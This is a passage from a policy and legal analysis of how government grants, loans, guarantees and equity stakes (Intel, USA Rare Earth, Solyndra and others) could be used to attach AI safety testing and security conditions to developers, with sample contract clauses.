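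The government had argued that public money frees up a group's private money for other uses, so the condition had to cover both. The majority rejected this for lack of evidence that it was happening. It also recognised that an agency could define almost any condition as part of its programme, and refused to let the outcome depend on that label. In dissent, Justice Scalia saw the policy as a reasonable way to choose partners who shared the government's aims. Many people would find that argument attractive for AI safety, since a government might reasonably prefer to fund developers that take the risks seriously. It can still favour those developers by looking at their record when it selects recipients, but it can't safely make them profess an opinion.

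The decision concerned speech, so it places fewer limits on conditions about conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Court upheld a law under which an entire university could lose its federal funding if one part of it, such as the law school, denied military recruiters equal access. The Court regarded this access as mainly a matter of conduct and reasoned that Congress could make it a condition of funding because it could have required it directly.

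### One data centre and all of a developer's models

Suppose a federal grant pays for one data centre and the agreement requires the developer to protect, test and report on all its models, including those it trains elsewhere with private money. A court would probably consider each requirement separately. The table applies the two decisions to four possible terms. No court has yet ruled on a clause like this, so the entries are predictions.

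| Term | Models at the funded data centre | The developer's other models |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights with listed controls | Low risk | Low risk under the First Amendment, but the agency must show a link to the programme |
| Send confidential test results and incident reports to the agency | Low risk | Moderate risk, since the firm could object to compelled speech |
| Delay release until an evaluator confirms that the safeguards work | Moderate risk | Higher risk, because a court might treat release as speech |
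| Publicly endorse the government's view of AI risk | High risk | High risk |

The term on weights is the easiest to extend. If the same weights are stored at three sites, protecting them only at the subsidised one would achieve little, so the agency can explain why the condition has to apply wherever the weights are held. This reasoning doesn't cover an unrelated model that has never been at the subsidised site.

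A condition that delays release is harder to defend, especially for open models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that publishing weights deserves the same protection. The government could reply that weights are purely functional and nobody reads them. If the developer won that argument, delaying publication of a privately funded model would look much like the control of speech outside the funded program that the Supreme Court rejected in 2013. The independent evaluator and fixed threshold in the earlier sample clause should reduce this risk but would not remove it.

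The drafter can limit the damage from losing such a case by dividing the clause:

> This Annex applies to (a) every Covered Model that anyone trains, stores or runs at the Funded Facility, and (b) every other Covered Model of the Recipient or an Affiliate. If a court holds that the Agency may not apply a term of this Annex to models under (b), that term continues to apply to models under (a).

A developer could get round part (a) by training its riskiest models elsewhere and using the subsidised building for routine work. The agency should therefore still ask for part (b), even though a court might strike it down. Foreign affiliates would have a weaker free-speech defence, because the Supreme Court held in 2020, in a second case between the same parties, that foreign organisations working abroad have no First Amendment rights.

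Even if the agency won the free-speech argument, it would also need statutory authority to regulate models it did not pay for. An agency relying on general words in a funding statute would have a weak case. A larger grant or a closer link between the funded building and the models would strengthen it.

### The dispute over holding shares

The statute normally makes clear that an agency may provide a grant or a loan, but most of the argument over share purchases is about whether the agency has the authority to make them. Roytburg notes that, of the four agencies with equity deals, only the DFC has clear statutory authority to own shares, and Congress designed that authority for development projects abroad. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026), who ran industrial-base policy at the Pentagon from 2023 to 2025, also lists the Small Business Administration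 among the few agencies with equity powers, but not Commerce.

Commerce relied on the CHIPS Act when it converted Intel's promised grants into shares in August 2025. In *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025), the law professor James Fallows Tierney argues that this was probably unlawful. He points out that the Act authorised grants but did not explicitly permit investment, whereas Congress explicitly permitted the Treasury to invest when it created the 2008 bank rescue programme. Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had proposed an amendment to require chip firms to give the government warrants, shares or senior debt, but it failed.

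The failed amendment is weaker evidence than it may seem. It would have required a return of this kind from every firm that took the subsidies. A legislator could oppose that requirement and still accept Commerce asking for shares in some cases. Courts also tend to be cautious about drawing conclusions from bills Congress did not pass.

According to Tierney, Commerce claims that its discretion over grant payments lets it ask for shares in return. The Cato Institute says this theory appears to rest on the Act's broad other transaction authority, and the Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* interprets the Intel deal the same way. Intel's earlier grant offers some support for this view because it included a profit-sharing term. The government can argue that if Commerce may require a share of a recipient's profits, it may take that share as stock. Tierney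 also quotes Peter Harrell's opinion that the government has "colorable legal authority" to take stakes in private companies, meaning that the legal argument is plausible but may still lose.

The critics seem to have the better argument on the text. The power to choose the terms of an agreement does not obviously include the power to become a shareholder. Shareholding continues after the funded project ends and brings votes and possible conflicts of interest. But the wording about appropriate terms is broad, and the outcome is hard to predict. Taylor-Kale considers the stakes potentially illegal but thinks equity could still be a useful tool if Congress set rules for it.

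Intel warned investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing, that a court, Congress or the executive branch could later find all or part of the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". A void contract has no legal effect from the start, while a voidable one stands until someone with the right to cancel it does so. In either case, a safety condition that appeared only in the share agreement could be lost along with the shares. The safer course is to put the condition in a separate funding agreement with its own payments and remedies, and to state that it continues if a court unwinds the share purchase.

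Intel's filing also describes a term worth copying, which lets Commerce amend the agreement on its own to comply with future changes in federal law. A similar term in an AI funding agreement would let the agency add new statutory testing duties without renegotiating the whole agreement.

### The Intel lawsuit, the auditors and Congress

No court has yet decided whether the Intel conversion was lawful. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and Commerce in Delaware's Chancery Court in March 2026. He argues that no law lets the government acquire the stock, that Intel received no meaningful payment for it, and that the contract is therefore void. Commerce moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that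 Intel and Commerce asked Judge Richard Andrews on 21 May to dismiss it.

Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants, according to *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026). The board's minutes recorded that the first proposed terms were not "attractive to the company". The judge will hear the case on 10 December. A dismissal would not necessarily settle the wider question, since the judge could find that Paisner is the wrong person to sue or that the directors acted within their discretion. But a ruling against the government would threaten many other deals. Commerce has based more than a dozen chip and quantum computing deals on the same Act, according to the Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*.

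The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) that Commerce considered whether a company would provide equity when setting the size of recent awards. The department had also amended existing awards for 14 companies. According to Manufacturing Dive, those amendments covered milestones and equity or profit-sharing, among other matters. GAO's recommendation concerned plans for chip research, so a drafter can cite the audit as evidence of Commerce's practice, but it is little help in establishing whether the department has the legal power to do this.

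Congress could end the uncertainty with a statute. Taylor-Kale wrote in July that Congress was considering using the renewal of the Defense Production Act, a law that supports defence manufacturing, to formally authorise equity stakes. *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (DeHaven, 2026) reports that some Republicans have also moved to put the stakes into law. Sanders's proposed stock tax on AI companies would go much further than any current deal, giving the government voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners. Sanders wants the government to use them to block decisions it considers harmful.

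A bill that authorised shareholding without mentioning conditions would solve only part of the problem for safety drafters, because the wider clause would still lack a statutory basis. One more sentence would provide it, by allowing agencies to require testing and security measures across a recipient's corporate group.

### Approval conditions in the European Union

The EU treaties generally prohibit state aid that distorts competition and affects trade between member states, unless an exemption applies. A government usually has to notify the European Commission of a large individual subsidy and wait for approval before paying it. The Commission can attach conditions to its approval, but more often its decision relies on commitments that the government and the firm offer during the talks.

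In August 2024, for example, the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a chip factory in Dresden led by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The recipient agreed to fill priority orders during a supply crisis and to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany. If a recipient uses aid in breach of such a decision, the Commission can order the member state to recover the money. The ministry and the firm therefore can't drop the commitment by agreement between themselves, the way Commerce and Intel dropped the clawback on Intel's earlier grant.

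A member state could offer a safety condition in the same way, such as a promise that the recipient will have outsiders test its models. The Commission would be unlikely to insist on one, because it assesses whether the benefits of the aid outweigh the harm to competition and trade. If a government buys shares on terms that a private investor would accept, the purchase does not count as state aid, so the Commission has no approval to attach a condition to.

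## Loans and loan guarantees: covenants and default

Federal agencies usually have clearer authority to lend than to buy shares, so a safety condition in a loan agreement avoids much of the legal doubt around the Intel deal. A loan also gives the agency several chances to enforce the condition, because a lender pays out the loan in stages, monitors the borrower for years and can demand its money back. But a lender mainly wants repayment, and a developer that breaks a safety condition may still be able to repay.

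### How a lender controls a borrower

The Commerce Department's agreement with USA Rare Earth (2026), signed on 3 June 2026 under the CHIPS Act for up to $1.3 billion, shows how this works in practice. The company plans to mine rare earths in Texas and make magnets. It has no AI models to test, but most of the agreement would work just as well for a company that does.

USA Rare Earth receives the money in separate advances. At least 90 days before each one, it must send Commerce evidence that it has reached the agreed milestone and met the other conditions. Commerce then has up to 90 days to check. The company must provide invoices for the costs it wants covered, and a finance officer must certify that it has enough money to finish its projects. Commerce can also refuse an advance if there is a default or even a "potential" default, which normally means a breach that will become a default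 if the borrower doesn't fix it in time.

Between advances, the company has to keep its covenants. For example, it must send regular reports, let officials inspect its books and meet liquidity requirements. It also must not abandon a project, or merge into another company without Commerce's consent. Commerce also has collateral, including a first claim on the project sites. After a default, Commerce could take over a project and finish building it.

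The agreement lists the events of default and gives the borrower 30 days to cure many ordinary breaches, 45 days to cure a breach of a major project contract, and no time to cure a materially false statement. After a default, Commerce can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, which is called acceleration. Acceleration is automatic only if the borrower becomes insolvent or dissolves.

The agreement also contains a cross-default clause, under which a breach of another agreement counts as a breach of this one. The threshold is $5 million, so if USA Rare Earth missed a payment on a $6 million bank loan and the grace period ran out, it would also be in default on its government-backed debt. Without the clause, the bank could seize assets while Commerce was still waiting for the company to miss a payment on the government-backed debt.

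### Where a safety covenant would go

If a drafter simply adds outside testing to the list of covenants, a breach might not count as a default under the wording of the USA Rare Earth agreement. Its catch-all clause excuses a breach if the breach could not reasonably be expected to have a "material adverse effect" and the borrower has fixed it in time, "if capable of being remedied". Loan agreements normally measure a material adverse effect by the damage to the borrower's finances, the project or the lender's rights.

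The worst safety breaches are often irreversible but financially harmless to the developer. For example, publishing the weights of an untested model cannot be undone and may not hurt the developer's finances. Read literally, the catch-all clause would then excuse the breach, because it has no material adverse effect and the developer could not have remedied it.

The agreement treats some covenants more strictly. A breach of the "Federal Requirements" covenant, which includes the CHIPS guardrails and whistleblower protections, is generally an event of default with no such excuse. A safety covenant should go there. It would still make sense to give the borrower time to fix small failures, such as a late report:

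> If the Recipient breaches the Safety Annex, the Agency shall not approve further advances until the Recipient complies. If the breach continues for 30 days, the interest rate on the whole loan rises by one percentage point until the Recipient complies. The breach becomes an Event of Default after 90 days, or at once if the Recipient deploys a Covered Model without the required report or gives a false certificate.

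In a hypothetical case, a developer has drawn $600 million of a $1 billion loan and sends an incident report six weeks late. The agency holds back the remaining $400 million until the report arrives. The higher interest rate costs the developer about $500,000 a month once it applies, which a large company would hardly notice. The delayed $400 million would matter much more, particularly if builders are waiting to be paid.

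If the same developer released a model without the evaluator's report, it would be in default that day. The agency could require a plan for withdrawing the model and completing the tests, ask a court to order compliance, or demand the $600 million. A developer could reduce this risk by drawing the whole loan before it released anything covered by the annex. The agency should therefore withhold the last advance until the developer has completed at least one full evaluation.

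Loan agreements can also bind a whole corporate group. Nine companies, including the parent and three English companies, signed the USA Rare Earth agreement as borrower entities. An agency lending to a subsidiary that builds data centres could likewise require the parent to sign.

The public agreements already contain several security covenants. USA Rare Earth can't spend the money on telecommunications and video surveillance equipment that federal law restricts, and neither the company nor its related companies may license technology or do joint research in violation of the guardrails. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend the company's right to request advances under those guardrails. Violating export controls is also a default, except for minor technical mistakes. The agreement includes statements about the company's cyber security, as does the Energy Department's 2024 loan agreement in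 Lithium Americas' *Form 6-K* (2024). These statements are useful because a lender can act if they turn out to be false, but they can't replace the detailed list of controls that a developer's model weights would need.

### How a guarantee differs from a direct loan

A direct lender can enforce its own conditions, but under a guarantee the agency that sets the conditions is not the lender. A private bank has little reason to enforce a safety covenant, or even to watch the borrower closely, when the government will cover much of its loss. The agency therefore needs its own agreement with the borrower and a right to approve each advance.

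The penalty for a safety breach has to fall on the borrower, for example through a higher guarantee fee or a stop on new advances. Cancelling the guarantee would hurt the bank, which had done nothing wrong, and banks that anticipated this risk would charge more or refuse to lend.

The difference between a guarantee and a direct loan is smaller when the lender is the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender under the Treasury. In the USA Rare Earth deal, the bank makes the loan and Commerce guarantees it, but the bank pays out each advance only after Commerce signs a notice of approval. If Commerce had to cover a missed payment, the company would owe Commerce that amount the same day, and Commerce would take over the bank's claims on the collateral. For someone drafting a safety covenant, this arrangement is close to a direct loan.

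### Tesla, Fisker and Solyndra

The Energy Department's loans to clean-technology firms after 2009 show how a lender's power changes when a borrower does well, falls behind or collapses.

The Department of Energy lent Tesla $465 million in 2010, and the company repaid the last $451.8 million on 22 May 2013, nine years early, according to Engadget's *Tesla Motors repays Department of Energy loan nine years early* (2013). Repayment ended the loan's covenants, much as large banks had escaped restrictions in 2009 by repaying their rescue money. The department described the repayment as a sign of the strength of its loan portfolio, according to Autoblog's *Tesla pays back $465M DOE loan* (2013). That is the right view for a lender, but a safety agency would have lost its power to enforce conditions on the most successful company in the programme.

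A loan covenant binds a borrower only until the loan is repaid, so a leading AI developer with private investors could repay a few days before releasing a model. A prepayment fee would make this more expensive, though a rich developer might simply pay it. It would be better to put the safety covenant in a separate agreement whose fixed term continues after repayment. The department had also taken a warrant from Tesla, but it couldn't exercise the warrant before late 2018, and the early repayment cancelled it. A warrant meant to back a safety promise should also survive repayment.

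Fisker, another maker of electric cars, fell behind. The department approved a $529 million loan in 2009, and by June 2010 a consultant to the department was asking whether the company was missing its milestones, according to Green Car Reports. The department kept paying out the loan for another year. Documents released in 2013 showed that officials took four months to notice that Fisker had missed an important production target, and paid it another $32 million in the meantime.

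The Department of Energy stopped paying Fisker in June 2011, by which time the company had drawn $192 million. The department later told the Center for Public Integrity (2013) that it stopped because Fisker had fallen short of the "rigorous milestones" in the agreement. It recovered about $28 million before putting the loan up for auction, according to WHYY's *Dept. of Energy to auction Fisker loan*. It sold the loan for $25 million in November 2013 and lost $139 million, according to Daly's *Energy loses $139M on loan to electric car maker* (2013).

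The power to refuse an advance kept $337 million in the Treasury in the case of Fisker, which is usually remembered as a failure. It would have kept another $32 million there if someone had checked on time whether Fisker had met its target. Under a safety covenant, the official who approves an advance should likewise have to see the evaluator's report first, rather than assume compliance because no one has reported a problem.

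The solar manufacturer Solyndra received a $535 million loan guarantee in September 2009 and had drawn about $528 million from the Federal Financing Bank before it filed for bankruptcy in September 2011, according to The Washington Times (2012). It was in financial trouble by the end of 2010, and in February 2011 the Department of Energy agreed to restructure the debt. Private investors made a new $75 million loan and got the right to be repaid first if the company was liquidated, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Blaze (2011).

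The White House budget office warned in January 2011 that liquidating Solyndra then would cost the government an estimated $141 million. Officials defended the restructuring as an attempt to protect taxpayers, and it was reasonable to try, since a finished factory might have been worth far more than a half-finished business. But the government gave up its priority for repayment, and after the restructuring it expected to recover only $24 million of a $527 million loan, a loss of about $503 million, according to Physics Today's *DOE support of Solyndra cost US government a half-billion dollars* (2012).

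The Solyndra case shows that a lender becomes less willing to enforce its terms as its exposure grows. Officials who relax financial terms to keep a company alive would probably relax a safety term too, especially if the tests were expensive or delayed a product that might bring in revenue. The case also shows why false certificates need a strict penalty. *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, summarises a four-year investigation that found the company's officials had given the department misleading information.

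### Federal loans for power, minerals and magnets

The Energy Department's loan office is now much larger. The Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) gives its available loan authority as more than $250 billion. Much of the new lending supports the electricity supply that data centres need:

- In November 2025 the department closed a $1 billion loan to Constellation to restart the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.
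- In June 2026 it announced $17.5 billion in conditional loans to speed up ten large reactors, which ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026) linked to demand from data centres.
- In July it closed a loan of up to $3.26 billion to AEP Texas, which should pay for about 100 transmission projects, according to Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*.
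- In October it offered Constellation another $5 billion to raise the output of 15 reactors, a commitment that Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates* describes as conditional.

These large loans are a poor way to get AI models tested because they go to power companies. A power company can promise to protect its control systems from hackers, but it can't promise anything about a customer's models. The department could ask the company to put safety terms in its contracts with data centres, but the company would then have to police its customers, and a developer could buy electricity elsewhere.

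The loans to mineral companies are more useful as models because the government has combined them with warrants. On 28 October 2024, Lithium Americas signed a $2.26 billion loan with the Energy Department to build a processing plant at Thacker Pass in Nevada. The borrower was a subsidiary, but Lithium Americas guaranteed the project's completion costs and repayment of the full loan. The interest rate matched the Treasury's borrowing rate, which made the loan very cheap for a mining company and gave the company a strong reason to keep the department satisfied.

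Lithium Americas had expected to draw the first money from its loan in mid-2025. By September it had drawn nothing, and the department was reportedly worried that low lithium prices would make repayment harder, according to The Northern Miner's *DOE agrees to buy 5% stake in Lithium Americas*. After renegotiation, the department allowed a first draw of $435 million and agreed to postpone $184 million of early debt payments. In return, the company promised another $120 million for the loan's reserve accounts and gave the department warrants to buy 5% of the company at one cent a share, along with warrants for 5% of its joint venture with General Motors.

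The department had a lot of power because the loan still had undrawn money, and it changed the terms nearly a year after signing. An agency could likewise add a missing safety covenant while money remains undrawn. If it did this often, though, companies would ask for more money up front or borrow elsewhere.

The warrants give the government little control. According to *Lithium Americas, GM Strike Deal for $435M DOE Loan*, exercising the joint venture warrants would leave voting rights unchanged, although the Department of Energy does get an observer on the board. The department presented the new terms as further protection for taxpayers (Department of Energy, 2025). Webb (2025) noted in *DoE restructures Lithium Americas deal, secures equity stake in Thacker Pass project* that the department has pointed to its earlier use of warrants, including in the Tesla loan. Warrants reward the government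 if the company does well, which is a sensible way to pay a lender for taking a risk, but their terms don't depend on how the company behaves.

The Pentagon used the same combination for Vulcan Elements, which makes rare-earth magnets. In November 2025 it conditionally committed to lend Vulcan $620 million and its partner ReElement Technologies $80 million, according to the Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Agrees to Joint $700M Conditional Loan Commitment*. ExecutiveGov reports that both companies were to provide warrants. Commerce added a $50 million incentive from its CHIPS programme and was to receive $50 million of Vulcan's equity. Two departments funding the same company could use a cross-default clause to reinforce each other's safety terms, or each could assume that the other was checking compliance.

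USA Rare Earth also had to give Commerce 16.1 million shares and 17.6 million warrants, according to Invezz (2026). Fortune (2026) put the stake at 8% to 16%, depending on how many warrants Commerce exercises. The debt has a 15-year term, so a safety covenant in a loan like this would need annexes that the agency can revise.

### The argument over a backstop for OpenAI

A federal guarantee for an AI developer's own borrowing would apply these tools to a company that releases models. In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's data centres, which would cost more than $1 trillion. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quoted her as saying that a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing". In remarks that The Blaze reproduced, she said it would also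 let the company borrow more against the same assets.

Friar withdrew the idea within a few days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, promised that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials had confirmed that a backstop was not under consideration.

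OpenAI's position was less clear than Altman's statement suggests. Particle News reported that in a letter to the White House on 27 October, the company had asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand the capacity to build AI servers, data centres and the power grid. Altman acknowledged discussing guarantees, but only for US chip factories. OpenAI could want guarantees for its suppliers and not for its own data centres, though it would benefit similarly if the guarantees made its chips cheaper.

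In a 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House about any plans to prop up AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In a later letter, released in January 2026, she accepted that loan guarantees can be important tools but objected to taxpayers taking the risks while executives and investors got rich (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The argument was mostly about money, though it would have been a good time to ask what OpenAI would promise in exchange for public support.

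The company might have promised a lot in return for a guarantee. If a guarantee reduced the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points, the borrower would save $2 billion a year. Thirty days of outside testing before each release would seem a small burden in comparison. But a guarantee of that size would be nearly 200 times as large as Solyndra's, and officials would find it hard to declare a default that might leave taxpayers with the bill. The government would therefore lose much of its leverage once it signed.

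Nvidia provided the guarantee instead. In July 2026 it was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion to help OpenAI lease a data centre campus in southern Ohio. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that the initial commitment had shrunk to less than $120 billion by late August. The final figure was $105 billion, and *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised in return to use only Nvidia equipment on the campus. The guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

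Nvidia's terms show that a guarantor can make a leading AI developer accept a condition about how it runs its business, not just about repayment. The condition helps Nvidia sell chips, and it is easy to check because an inspector can see whose chips are in the building.

The US government also had leverage in Ohio. It controls the site's power, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in deciding who would get it, according to *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch 2026, Wall Street Journal). Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to Lutnick about the site. Because several developers were competing for the same electricity, the Commerce Department could have asked each of them for a safety commitment without offering a loan.

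### Would a lender ever call a default over safety?

The main objection to safety covenants is that loan officials want the loan repaid, so they are unlikely to call a default over a missing test report. A developer that skips an evaluation and releases its model early may earn more and repay sooner. Calling a default would put a healthy loan at risk, and cross-default clauses in the developer's other loans could let private lenders demand repayment too.

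This argument is convincing about acceleration. Solyndra received easier terms even when its problem was financial, the kind lenders care about most. A safety covenant backed only by acceleration would probably deter no borrowers after the first year.

But a lender has many other options. The USA Rare Earth agreement lets Commerce use its remedies in any order, and the first one listed is a written notice that requires a corrective plan. The table compares the steps that would matter most for a safety breach.

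| Step | Does it still work after the last advance? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next advance | No | The borrower may have other money |
| Require a corrective plan | Yes | It needs a stronger threat behind it |
| Raise the interest rate | Yes | A rich borrower may just pay |
| Ask a court to order compliance | Yes | It may take too long to stop a release |
| Reject the group's future applications | Yes | It matters only if the group wants more public money |
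| Demand the whole loan | Yes | It could bankrupt the borrower |

The USA Rare Earth agreement lets Commerce seek a court order enforcing certain duties, including reporting, inspections and the guardrails, without proving financial loss. The company also promises not to argue that damages would be enough. This approach suits safety conditions well because the harm from an untested model would fall mainly on the public. A judge could still refuse the order, so an AI funding agreement should explain why late testing would not repair the damage.

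Federal lenders also pursue aims that have little to do with repayment. The Lithium Americas loan included forms for reporting on the workforce and community benefits. More recently, the Department of Energy removed "intermittent energy sources", mainly wind and solar power, from utility loans planned under President Biden. A safety covenant would therefore not be unusual in a federal loan. It is less certain that officials would enforce one, because the Tesla, Fisker and Solyndra cases never tested such a term.

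On balance, the reply to the objection is right while a good part of the loan is still undrawn. The government loses nothing by refusing an advance, and the Fisker case shows that officials will refuse one, even if late. After the last advance, the objection is much stronger, and the agency has to rely mostly on a court.

The loan agreement could let an agency other than the lender decide whether the borrower has broken the safety covenant, so that the loan office would not have to declare a breach that damages its own portfolio. The agreement could also require the borrower to negotiate narrower clauses with its private lenders, allowing them to demand repayment only if the government has actually demanded its own money back. Officials could then declare a safety default, stop the advances and go to court without exposing the company to repayment demands from all its private lenders at once.

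## Shares without control: Intel and the stakes that followed

A company can end a lender's rights by repaying the loan, but it generally can't force a holder of ordinary shares to sell. Holding shares could therefore help a government maintain a safety condition through several generations of AI models. But a minority shareholder has few rights, and in its largest deal, with Intel, the US government gave up most of its freedom to vote.

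### What a minority shareholder can do

Intel is a Delaware corporation, like most large US companies, and Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of the business. Shareholders elect the board and vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter, but not on products. A government that owned 10% of an AI developer could not vote on whether to release a model, even if its shares had full voting rights.

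A 10% block can still matter in a close board election. Shareholders can also submit proposals for a vote at the annual meeting, such as one asking the company to let outsiders test its models. These proposals are usually advisory, but a board that ignores one backed by a clear majority may face a harder election the next year.

If directors neglect their duties, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI developer might face a similar claim if they never asked about dangerous capabilities. But the Blue Bell suit came after the deaths, and damages in these cases normally go to the company rather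 than the victims. A board with even a mediocre monitoring system would also be much harder to sue.

Shareholders can see little that the public can't. Delaware lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, but since a 2025 change in the law this right mainly covers formal documents like board minutes and papers prepared for directors. Shareholders usually couldn't get an evaluator's report that never went to the board. An unhappy shareholder can sell its shares, but that doesn't stop the company from releasing a model.

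### The Intel share agreement

In the agreement of 22 August 2025, the Commerce Department promised Intel $8.87 billion in return for up to 433.3 million shares. About $5.7 billion of this was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS grant. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make secure chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Intel said in a press release that it would continue to meet its obligations under that programme.

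Commerce received 274.6 million of the 433.3 million shares when the deal closed on 27 August. Intel holds the other 158.7 million in escrow and releases one for every $20 of Secure Enclave money it receives. Commerce can't vote or sell these shares until Intel releases them. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) valued the full stake, including the shares in escrow, at $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026, when Intel's share price was $102.99. At that price, the shares Commerce received at closing were worth $28.3 billion.

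If any shares remain in escrow when the Secure Enclave payments end, Commerce gets half of them for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. According to Intel, this applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, so Commerce could benefit from its own failure to pay. If the share price were $30, for example, Commerce could pay $40 for two shares worth $60, a gain of $20, or pay nothing and get one share worth $30. Anyone who uses escrow to back a safety condition should make sure that the government can't profit by breaking its own side of the deal.

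The voting terms are the main reason to call the stake passive. Commerce must vote for every nominee and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against any that it doesn't. If an AI developer signed the same terms and its other shareholders proposed outside testing over the board's objection, the government would have to vote against the testing. The stake could therefore make such a proposal harder to pass than if the government owned nothing.

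Commerce can, however, vote as it likes on proposals that would break the share agreement or the warrant, seriously impair Intel's ability to comply with them, or seriously harm the company's relationship with the US government. It also never has to vote in a way that would break the law.

These exceptions would be more useful if Intel had promised more about how it would run its business. Most of its promises concern the shares, and about 12 of the 27 pages in the agreement Intel published explain how the company must help Commerce register and sell them. The agreement gives Commerce no board seat. But if a similar agreement included a safety annex, the same exceptions would let the government vote as it chose on any proposal that would break the annex.

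Commerce had to keep its shares for a year. Since 27 August 2026 it has been free to sell them, but only through broadly syndicated offerings, which normally spread shares among many buyers. A safety condition should therefore bind the company for a fixed term, whether or not the government still owns shares.

Commerce can amend the agreement on its own only when federal statutes change, so a new executive order on AI testing would not allow it to do so.

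### A warrant that punishes a business decision

The warrant tied to Intel's 51% ownership of its foundry business comes closest to a condition on the company's conduct. If Intel's stake falls below that level before late August 2030, other than through an internal reorganisation, Commerce can buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Intel can choose to pay Commerce's profit on the warrant in cash instead of issuing the shares.

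At the July 2026 share price, that profit would be about $20 billion. At $25 a share, roughly Intel's price when it signed, it would have been $1.2 billion. The cost of selling the foundry has therefore risen with the company's value. A penalty that grows in this way would suit an AI developer, which might be worth ten times as much by the time it releases a dangerous model as it was at signing. A fixed fine that seemed heavy at signing could be trivial by then.

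A safety version could use the same structure:

> If the Recipient or an Affiliate deploys a Covered Model without the report that the Safety Annex requires, the Agency may exercise the Warrant for the number of shares in Annex C. From that day until the Recipient complies, the Agency may vote all its shares as it wishes.

Annex C should set a small number of shares for a late report and a larger number for a release with no report. A court may refuse to enforce a payment that is far out of proportion to the breach, and $20 billion for a report two days late would be easy to challenge. The clause also has no effect after the warrant expires, so the warrant should last at least as long as the safety annex.

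### What the amendment removed

On the day the share deal closed, Commerce and Intel also amended the company's 2024 grant agreement. The table compares the original text, in Intel's *Exhibit 2.2*, with the amendment.

| Subject | Agreement of November 2024 | After 27 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Commerce paid as Intel reached agreed stages of each project | Removed |
| Profit sharing | Intel owed Commerce part of each project's cash flow above a threshold | Removed |
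| Workforce terms | Annexes on construction wages and workforce activities | Only what the law requires |
| Reports and inspections | Intel filed regular reports, and officials could visit and audit its projects | General terms removed |
| Sale of Intel or its foundry | Commerce could demand its money back if the sale broke agreed conditions | Only limits on control by prohibited persons or "foreign entities of concern" |
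| Unfinished projects | Commerce could recover money if a project missed its final deadline | Kept, with a new definition of completion |
| Use of the money | Eligible costs only | Kept |
| CHIPS guardrails | Limits on expansion in certain countries and on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |

The surviving terms are weaker than the last column suggests. Under the amendment, Intel's projects are complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, whatever state the factories are in. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce treated all six projects as complete at once, according to GAO. Commerce can still recover money for unfinished projects, but that power no longer applies to any of the six.

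The ban on foreign control and Intel's commitments to its workers last only until the same completion date. On a literal reading, both expired as soon as their new versions took effect. But Intel's summary for investors lists the limits on foreign control among the restrictions that remain, so the parties may not read the text that way.

The new deal may have improved Commerce's position on one point, a sale of the foundry. Under the old agreement, Commerce could recover at most the grant money it had paid if Intel made a forbidden sale. The warrant could now bring in more than twice the whole grant. Tierney says Intel got "capital without conditions", which is fair for most of the deal but not for this term.

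### Do conditions in a statute last longer?

A condition seems more likely to survive renegotiation if it is in a statute than if it is only in a contract. In the share agreement, Commerce released Intel from its grant obligations "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable Law". The parties dropped nearly everything they could and kept the guardrails, which Congress had written into the CHIPS Act. Other companies' agreements fit the same pattern. Nine companies negotiated changes to their workforce terms, which GAO says included removing requirements to provide childcare. Those requirements came from Commerce's own funding rules, not from the Act.

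But a contract term can survive if the agency wants to keep it. Intel still has to cover up to $2 billion of claims that third parties bring against Commerce over the projects or the use of the money. The guardrails may have survived partly because both parties in Congress want to limit China's access to chips, and a safety condition might not have such broad support.

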